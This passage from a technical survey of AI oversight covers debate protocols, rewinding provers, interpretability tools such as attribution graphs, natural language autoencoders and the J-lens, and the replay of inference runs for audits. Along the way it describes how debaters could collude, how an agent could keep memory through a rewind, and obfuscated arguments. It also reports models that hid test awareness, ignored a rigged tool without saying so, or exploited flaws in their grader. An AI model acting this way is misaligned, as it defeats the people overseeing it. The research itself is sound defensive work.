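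A constant number of judgements can also be very large. In the published protocol, the verifier settles an objection with 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K, which comes to about 20 million human answers even for K = 1. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the theorem by the same authors uses different ones. The theorem shows how the need for human judgement grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many judgements one debate would need.

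Human raters take part only in training. Once the system is in use, its operators trust A's output unless B objects, so they would not notice if the two models cooperated in a lie. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption that this won't happen the most worrying one in debate. Debate needs one truthful model, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already acknowledged that this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Chen and colleagues also object that the debaters must have equal abilities. This objection is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole task and predict human judgements very accurately.

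### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the complete argument. For a large software change, A would have to explain every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. A recursive debate is much shorter. A splits its claim into subclaims, B disputes one, A splits that one further, and they continue until the judge can settle the dispute.

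A dishonest debater, A, can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that neither debater can check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The other debater, B, may know that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which subclaim is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in empirical work on debate.

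Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because if neither of them can find it, Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong, and he wins. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than Alice.

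Under the protocol, Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their subclaims. To win, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to hold is unstable, because lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% allows for one to be false. A stable argument has some redundancy, like a program with enough tests that no single test is decisive. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of its authors found the error and corrected the definition.

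When a question has no stable argument, an honest Bob still wins on average, so the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. As *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains, instability therefore doesn't lead to false outputs, but a protocol that often gives no answer isn't very useful. A theorem can't settle how many important questions have stable arguments. Another open question, raised by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is whether researchers can reduce Bob's work, which depends on the depth and branching of the argument, its stability and the permitted error. AISI also asks whether a protocol could restore counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate gave up, without bringing back obfuscation.

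### What an honest debater can still convey

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can choose true evidence that wins the debate but also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to assess.

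The paper analyses doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers, where A shifts its stated probability slightly up or down in each round depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Shifts smaller than 1/(16d) have almost no effect on who wins. With K = 1, that allows shifts of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. For shifts of size Δ over T rounds, the theorem guarantees that the transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it is on the order of the whole fact. Reaching that point takes on the order of six million rounds at the largest permitted shift. The paper's discussion gives a faster rate, proportional to ΔT, which doesn't match the theorem. The result assumes that no step is nearly certain to come out one way, so it has little bearing on mostly deterministic computations.

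One countermeasure is to let B also object when A's probabilities lean persistently in one direction over a window of W rounds. B can detect a steady lean of about 1/(d√W), so over 10,000 rounds it can detect leans about a hundred times smaller than in a single round. The verifier has to do more work to check these objections. The method also catches only this strategy. It would miss a debater who selects from true evidence, as in the bridge example, because that debater doesn't need to misstate any probability.

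### Robust computations

In general, a single prover is not enough for computations that consult an oracle. If it were, the dependence on a truthful debater would matter less. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no method gives short, quickly checkable proofs for every computation that consults a random oracle, whose answers are like coin flips. This holds even if the verifier only needs protection from provers with limited computing power.

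Suppose a program asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result. If the prover lies about a single answer, a verifier who checks 1,000 at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the lie. In a debate, B would point to the false answer.

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only *ε-robust* computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If ε is 1%, a prover who wants a false output has to falsify more than 1% of the answers. A verifier who checks 300 random answers then has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones, regardless of how many oracle queries the computation makes.

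The prover first supplies a list of all the oracle's answers. Once these are fixed, the rest is an ordinary computation, which the verifier can check with an ordinary interactive proof. The verifier then asks the real oracle a few of the questions. The hard part is preventing the prover from changing its list after learning which entries the verifier will check, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. The protocols use checksums or cryptographic commitments to prevent this. In the table, the chance of accepting a false output is at most 2 to the power of −σ for the first two protocols, and d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers. The table omits constant factors, and its second row also omits logarithmic factors.

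| Setting | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Provers it is secure against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | all |
| Robust, questions in d levels | σd/ε | all |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | those with limited computing power |

With ε at 1% and σ at 20, the first protocol needs on the order of 2,000 questions, and the second on the order of 10,000 if there are five levels.

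The last protocol doesn't require robustness, but its oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. A false list of answers then disagrees with the truth at almost every point, so one random question is enough. A standard method extends any database to such a polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trustworthy source of values for the extended database, not just for its original entries. No comparable extension exists for human judgement.

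Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority. But their main example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, doesn't fit this requirement well. One bad passage out of 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable, so changing one answer can change the verdict. Asking several people about each passage helps with careless readers, but a prover can still change the verdict by falsifying about half the answers on one passage. Since that is one in 2,000 of all the answers, the verifier would need thousands of checks, more than the 1,000 needed to ask about every passage once. Robust protocols suit questions that depend on the overall balance of many judgements. They are far less useful for finding a single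 hidden defect than a debater who has a reason to expose it.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike the provers in classical theory, an AI model may run on a machine that the overseer controls. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model has worked out its answers, asks one question, then restores the saved state before asking the next. Because the model doesn't remember the first question, it can't adapt its second answer to it. This has the same effect as having the model write down all its answers in advance, without the computational overhead of cryptography.

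After reading the circuit once, the verifier does work roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and asks the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions. Apart from answering the verifier, the honest prover does work proportional to the size of the computation, which must still be robust.

In a test on circuits that made between 256 and 67 million calls to an image classifier, which served as the oracle, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls. The chance of accepting a false output was at most about one in a trillion. Such certainty from so few random checks implies that a cheating prover would have to falsify something like 30% of the answers, so these circuits were unusually robust. The classifier took little compute, and the verifier was faster than running the whole circuit only when the circuit made about seven million calls or more. At the largest size, it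 took an eighth of the time. If the oracle were a person, the number of questions would matter much more than the verifier's computing time.

The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model answering questions in a sealed environment may have nowhere to do this. An agent with a file system, a network connection or a second copy of itself to talk to could preserve information through a rewind. Cross-examination in debate depends on the same kind of isolation.

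### What each guarantee requires

All these methods check that certain instructions, applied to a certain input, lead to a certain output, so someone must first state the instructions. Debates about natural-language tasks also require that people be able to judge every step of the written argument, given enough time. If the instructions are just a network's own arithmetic, the proof shows that the arithmetic was done correctly but doesn't explain it.

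The consequences of a broken assumption vary:

| Method | Main conditions | If a condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | The server fixes its result before the random draw | A false product can pass |
| Refereed delegation | One party is honest, and honest runs match exactly | Two liars pass, or honest parties appear to disagree |
| Interactive proof | No oracle, and a depth far below the circuit's size | The proof doesn't apply, or saves little |
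| Doubly-efficient debate | One debater is honest and predicts human judgement well, and K is small | A false output can pass, or the judgements become too many |
| Prover-estimator debate | An honest estimator, and a stable argument for the claim | Without honesty a false claim can pass; without stability a true one may fail |
| Single prover, robust computation | A small share of false answers can't change the output | A false output can pass |
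| Rewinding | Robustness, and no memory outside the saved state | A false output can pass |

An overseer can enforce some of these conditions directly, such as the order of the random draw or, with enough control of the machine, the lack of outside memory. Robustness is harder to confirm because it depends on what the output would have been under a vast number of different answers. An overseer can't confirm honesty by examining the protocol, so a developer who relies on debate needs separate evidence that training has produced it.

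## Why a learned network is not a clean universal machine

A language model's arithmetic is the only part of its instructions that anyone can state exactly. Training determined the 70 billion weights in LLaMA 3-70B, and no programmer decided what any one of them should do. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights the way a reader can work out, from the six rules of Hennie's example machine, that it moves a block of 1s to the right.

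### Program, memory and instructions

| | Hennie's universal machine | LLaMA 3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 94 cells of tape, separate from the data | 70 billion weights, plus whatever the prompt asks for |
| Instructions | Six rules with fixed meanings | Multiplications and additions whose role depends on the context |
| Memory | Cells that hold one symbol each | Vectors of 8,192 numbers in which many concepts overlap |
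| Length of a run | Unlimited | 80 layers per token, and more only by writing more tokens |

A learned network stores procedures and facts in the same weights. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, recall how many legs it has and combine the two steps. A programmer would keep the facts in a table and write the steps as code, but a network uses the same matrices for both and has no index of which weights do what.

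Concepts also share activations. Interpretability researchers often treat an activation vector as a sum of directions, one for each active concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses one direction for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 3-70B, that would mean 128,256 directions in 8,192 dimensions, or almost sixteen per dimension. Many different sums of directions would then give the same 8,192 numbers, so even a perfect recording of an activation vector doesn't determine which sum describes it.

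A universal machine receives its program as input on a separate stretch of tape, in a fixed code. A language model receives instructions, questions and quoted documents as one stream of tokens, and any of them can change how it processes the rest. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied a suitable adjective, but the concept "adjective" was not among the leading words in its activations. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the concept appeared at three positions in the passage.

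The computation is still accessible. A forward pass is a known, finite graph of arithmetic operations, so it always finishes and the halting problem does not arise. But testing every input is infeasible, because there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

### Why training produces a mixture

A short, readable program for solving problems does exist, but it is far too slow to use. Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal solver can find a solution within a time of

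T_U ≤ 2^ℓ · T_A,

where T_A is the time that the best program for the task would take and ℓ is the length of that program in bits. If the best program is 100 bits long, the factor 2^ℓ is about 10³⁰. Experience with related problems lets the solver describe the same program more briefly, for example by reusing parts of old solutions. If only 20 bits remain to be found, the factor falls to about a million.

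Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this result to language models that reason in text. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution, and that the complexity of the process that generated the data limits this speed-up. They conclude that simplicity helps people explain a model but does not necessarily help the model learn. If they are right, the mass of detail a trained network absorbs makes it both fast and hard to describe. Their theorems concern ideal solvers on tasks with a reliable checker, so they give a reason to expect this trade-off but don't measure it in any real network.

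### Tools, files and programs written out as text

An agent with tools runs part of its computation on an ordinary computer. A shell command has a fixed meaning, a file has an address, and an overseer can log both. This part of the run is as easy to follow as any other software. But the network still chooses the commands and interprets the results.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log of the run shows the tool call, the wrong result and the right answer, but not where the right answer came from.

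External memory makes the boundary between program and data even less clear. A note an agent saved in an earlier run and a web page written by a stranger both enter the prompt as ordinary tokens, and either can act as an instruction. An overseer therefore has to keep track of everything the agent can read, including files it wrote several runs ago.

Transformers trained to execute programs are the best counterexample to the contrast with universal machines. If one wrote out the program's complete state after every step, as Hennie's machine leaves it on the tape, a few lines of ordinary code could check each state against the one before, and the overseer wouldn't need to know anything about the weights. The network would be slow and would have to be very accurate. If it had a 99.99% chance of getting each step right, it would finish 10,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The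 checker would catch the mistakes, but checking requires the program, and a developer who has a program for the task can just run it, but language models are most useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

Language models' ordinary written reasoning is less orderly than a universal machine's steps. In an example from Achille and Soatto, a model looking for the zeros of a cubic polynomial writes lines such as "1+5-74+120=52", where the left side works like code and the right side is its result, and adds comments around them. They argue that this isn't the trace of an underlying algorithm, because the model makes up each new instruction in response to earlier results.

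### The informed oversight problem

An overseer who sees only an action can miss the reason behind it. Paul Christiano called this the *informed oversight problem*. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates his plagiarism example, in which an agent has to write an original critical analysis using the material in a library, and an overseer rewards good work. If the agent copies from an obscure book, the overseer may reward the copy, even if they could have written a better analysis themselves, because they can't tell from the text alone that it was copied.

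According to *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, rewards lead an agent to do its best only if the agent can't tell where the overseer's judgement is mistaken. In one of the entry's examples, an agent solves a Sudoku and hands over only some of the digits. A more capable overseer can solve the Sudoku too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer's will usually differ from the agent's, so the overseer can't tell whether the digits belong to any complete solution.

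The agent could settle that question by showing its full solution. A comment on the entry contrasts this with one of the entry's other examples, in which the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages. Anyone who knows of a hidden message can prove it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. In that case, the overseer depends on someone having a reason to present evidence against an action. Debate creates that reason by giving the task to an opponent, who must also know how the action came about.

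Two early proposals tried to change the agent's incentives:

- *Rare detection.* *Improbable Oversight* lets the overseer name forbidden actions and sets the rewards so that the agent always prefers a permitted action to a known forbidden one. An overseer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising a copied passage could then still deter copying. For an agent that weighs expected rewards, the penalty must be more than a thousand times what it gains by copying.
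- *Paid explanations.* Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, rewards the agent for explaining its actions, but only when the explanation contains something new. An agent that knows a deceptive trick does best by using it once and explaining it. The overseer remembers the explanation, so the trick earns nothing the second time.

Saunders points out that an agent may learn a trick some time before it learns to explain it, and that nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. The proposal also fails for tricks whose explanations don't carry over to new cases. An overseer could inspect the agent's computation directly instead of relying on its cooperation, but as the Arbital entry notes, the overseer would then need some understanding of how the agent works inside.

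### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano later proposed a demanding standard, in which an overseer should know everything the computation "knows". Seeing the same inputs isn't enough, because an agent defending a computer network might recognise an attack from traffic that the overseer can also see but can't interpret. The standard is easy to meet for some computations. Linear regression fits a line to a set of points, and a person with the same points probably knows everything the line "knows", even though fitting it by computer is much easier than choosing it by hand.

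A harder case is an intuition that someone trusts because it has been right before. The mathematician Ramanujan was famous for stating theorems without proofs, and others could check some and come to trust the rest. Christiano sees a problem when the source of the intuitions contains further facts that past successes can't test. In the worst case, a system gives true answers to win trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its record would look the same as an honest system's, so the overseer would have to know about the plan.

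In an online discussion of this idea, one participant suggested that an overseer might only need to understand a model well enough to rule out anything harmful, which might be much easier than reverse-engineering it completely. Christiano answered that the overseer has to know what information the model has. This requires less than a full understanding of what the model does, and it doesn't depend on a definition of harm.

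Searching only for harm is a more modest aim that could save a great deal of work, but the overseer needs some way to decide which parts of a computation are safe to ignore. The plagiarism example shows why this is difficult. To rule out copying, the overseer has to know whether a passage came from a book, but until they know that it did, nothing marks its source as worth looking for.

### Attribution graphs

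Researchers have since built several tools for recovering part of the information a network holds or the computation it performs. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used *attribution graphs* to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 finishes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". They found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it had written any of the second line.

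An attribution graph starts with features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder or similar tool finds in a network's activations. Gradients measure how much an output changes when a number inside the network changes slightly, and the method uses them to estimate how much each feature contributed to one particular output. Researchers then work out what the important features represent and trace the connections between them.

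Each attribution graph covers one completion of one prompt and inherits the errors of the sparse autoencoder behind it. Interpreting the graph also takes skilled work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

The graphs can still help check a specific suspicion. In the case of the rigged tool, a graph showed, at least in outline, why Opus 4.6 replied as it did, which the log did not show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model had computed its answer before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, this feature outweighed another for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

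### Natural language autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues had to interpret features one by one. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector directly into a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* writes a description of one activation vector, and the *reconstructor* predicts the vector from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

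Accuracy here is the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore still miss a fifth to two-fifths of the variation, and each one covers a single layer at a single token.

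The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. In a description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the line about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. In another test, they changed a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model became more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for.

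The tool has been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, so the researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

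Many claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included the name of a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. They could check only claims about the input text, and no such check exists for claims about what the model was planning.

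The descriptions can also miss a suspicion that the model states in its own text. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and the testers check whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per response and found signs of this suspicion less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. In ten of 16 evaluations, though, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never stated it.

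A test on about 900 competition maths problems was less encouraging. It used publicly available autoencoders for three open models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers changed a number in one problem and compared the resulting activations. For all three models, the average activation was closer to the actual activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was, so the reconstruction error was larger than the difference they wanted to detect. Google's Gemma 3 answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. Only 16% of the descriptions before these correct answers looked like a line of reasoning, as did one description before the 78 wrong answers. Another language model, given only the problem and ten attempts, could invent descriptions that allowed equally good reconstructions. A plausible account of a model's reasoning may therefore be only a good guess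 from the question. The open models may also have done little reasoning to find.

The autoencoder is better suited to auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the model's knowledge of the scoring flaws, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

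### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, asks how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later output. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. They take the average over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects general tendencies and not the use of a concept in one text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description. A walk-through in Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

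For the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

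Some of these directions work a little like variables in a program. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same change gave the right answer for China each time. Changing a variable in an ordinary program would always work, but over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded in only 76, or in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

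The *J-space* consists of the states that a few J-lens directions can describe. It operates from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network's layers, with about 25 directions active at a time. These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, either because the model has no concepts of the kind the lens reads there or because the lens can't detect them. The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name.

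Much of the reasoning depends on this small part of the activations. The researchers built a separate representation of the unspoken step in 90 questions and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which carried most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they blocked its influence on the J-space. The fraction of variance a tool explains is therefore a poor measure of how much of the reasoning it captures. An autoencoder that scores 0.8 on this measure could in principle lose the part that determines the answer.

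Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke its lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the number appeared there, and changing it changed the answer.

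Removing the ten strongest directions at each token had similarly uneven effects. Removing them over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy to almost nothing on questions with an unspoken step. Accuracy hardly fell on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. On maths problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

The line-width test clearly shows the J-lens falling short of Christiano's standard, because the model used a fact that the lens didn't show. In two models that developers had trained to misbehave, the lens did show revealing words, such as "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. This is good evidence that the lens can expose some bad intentions. But a harmful habit that needs no more deliberation than breaking a line might never appear in the J-space.

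### What it takes to read every token

Both tools add a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, however long the run is, but one adds far more than the other. The figures in the table are for a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 3-70B, a reply of 2,000 tokens and a verbalizer that uses its full limit of about 500 tokens per description. They exclude the one-off work of training the autoencoder or computing the lens.

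| What the overseer computes | Extra computation, as a share of writing the reply |
|---|---|
| J-lens score for one chosen word, in one layer | about 0.00001% |
| J-lens scores for all words, in 25 layers | about 40% |
| Autoencoder descriptions of 50 tokens | up to 1,250% |
| Autoencoder descriptions of all 2,000 tokens | up to 50,000% |

Checking for one word takes only 8,192 multiplications per token, but the overseer must know which word to look for. For a reply that takes six minutes to read, the full set of descriptions would contain up to a million tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need up to 50 hours to read them. In practice another model has to read them, as the graders in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments did, so the overseer depends on that model too.

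### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center is working on a method to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something over a whole range of inputs, without following individual runs. This matters most for rare failures. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion inputs needs about three billion runs without a failure. A model that behaves badly only in circumstances the tester never tries would pass any number of test runs.

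A calculation for a single artificial neuron illustrates the idea. The neuron receives two independent inputs, x and y, which follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It computes 3x + 4y and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Sampling 10,000 random inputs would give a typical error of about 0.03. In a deep network, the outputs of one layer no longer follow a normal distribution, and they depend on one another. ARC's method describes these outputs with *cumulants*, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and the variance, and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's.

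ARC conjectures that for any network design and any level of precision, some estimator based on the network's structure does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. In a personal overview of the work, an ARC researcher reports an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network without attention, when the inputs are normally distributed. The error bound holds on average over possible settings of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for a particular trained network. The researcher leaves the extension to transformers to others.

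ARC calls an estimator *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. For example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) could be scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 of these scores are known, and 520 are +1 and 480 are −1, a sampler estimates the average of all the scores as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats the scores as unrelated, so the 1,000 known scores don't change what it expects of the rest. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This could be badly wrong if the scores are in fact related. ARC hopes that in such cases someone can always find the structure responsible and supply it to the estimator as advice.

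Trained networks are full of such structure. Their weights are far from random, so an estimator built for random weights will give wrong results on them. ARC's researchers say in their overview that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, shows what advice might look like. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so a short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the whole training. The advice might therefore have to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

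The finished weights may not be enough to understand a network, even in principle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless, as with Krumm and Müller's encrypting machine. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms. The overseer would then do much of its work during training instead of while the model is in use, and nobody yet knows how much work this would take.

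ARC also has a goal, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, that would apply directly to the plagiarism example. It would recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as an analysis that reads well because the agent copied it. According to the overview, nobody has managed to turn this goal into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well.

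## Experiments on replaying or proving a model's run

An overseer can check a network's arithmetic by replaying a run, without understanding any of it. On real servers, the replay often differs from the original even when everyone is honest, though the two should match exactly because a forward pass is fixed arithmetic. Some researchers have changed the servers so that reruns match, and others have measured the differences well enough to recognise tampering despite them. Cryptographic proofs avoid the rerun but take far more computation.

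### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store most of a network's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

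A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and the order of the additions affects how the result is rounded. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and for each operation it runs a small GPU program called a kernel. The serving software chooses kernels, and how they divide a long sum among the chip's processors, to suit the size of the batch, so one user's request can change the last digits of another user's activations. The type of GPU and the software version also affect the order. Xin, Feng and colleagues explain in *DETENT* (2026) that the boundary between prefill and decode does too, because a server that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes another 50 will group its additions differently from one that prefills all 150. An auditor who replays a finished reply in one parallel pass therefore changes the order of the additions.

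These effects remain even with greedy decoding, in which the sampler always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs.

A rounding difference changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, but every later token then depends on the change. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

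The differences matter much more to an auditor than to a user. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to two models at three levels of server load. With ordinary settings, the wording of the reply changed on 484 problems for Llama-3.1-70B and 790 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The final answer changed on 16 and 33 problems respectively, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.3 percentage points. An auditor who treated any change of wording as a sign of tampering would have raised false alarms on 37% to 60% of the problems.

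### Making runs repeatable

A server could avoid the problem by handling one request at a time, but it would lose most of its speed. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source serving programs, soon offered deterministic modes based on this idea. Gond and colleagues found that, for one matrix product from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary kernel reached 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant one 194 trillion. A single request that needed a repeatable output also slowed down all the others. With 11 requests in progress, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in ordinary mode and about 415 in deterministic mode.

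LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate tokens quickly and then checks them. After a few dozen tokens, it runs them through the network again in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the key-value cache with the one from the checking pass, so that rounding differences can't affect later tokens. Only requests that need repeatability are checked.

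Checking tokens in larger windows takes less computation per token, but a mismatch then throws away more work. In one test, recomputation added about 7% with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests in a single pass.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order once the server has chosen them, and that results vary because the batch affects which kernel it chooses. Their system, Detent, analyses the selection program and fixes the few values through which the batch affects it. Six values were enough for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent then tunes these values for the expected traffic, which took between 10 and 19 minutes per workload. If the traffic changes, the old values can slow the server down. In the worst case, it took 4.17 times as long per token as with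 the right values.

| Method | Model and hardware | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 63% lower speed for one matrix product |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 24–36% lower throughput |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 repeatable | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 2% lower throughput |
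| LLM-42, all requests repeatable | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | about 40% lower throughput on chat requests |
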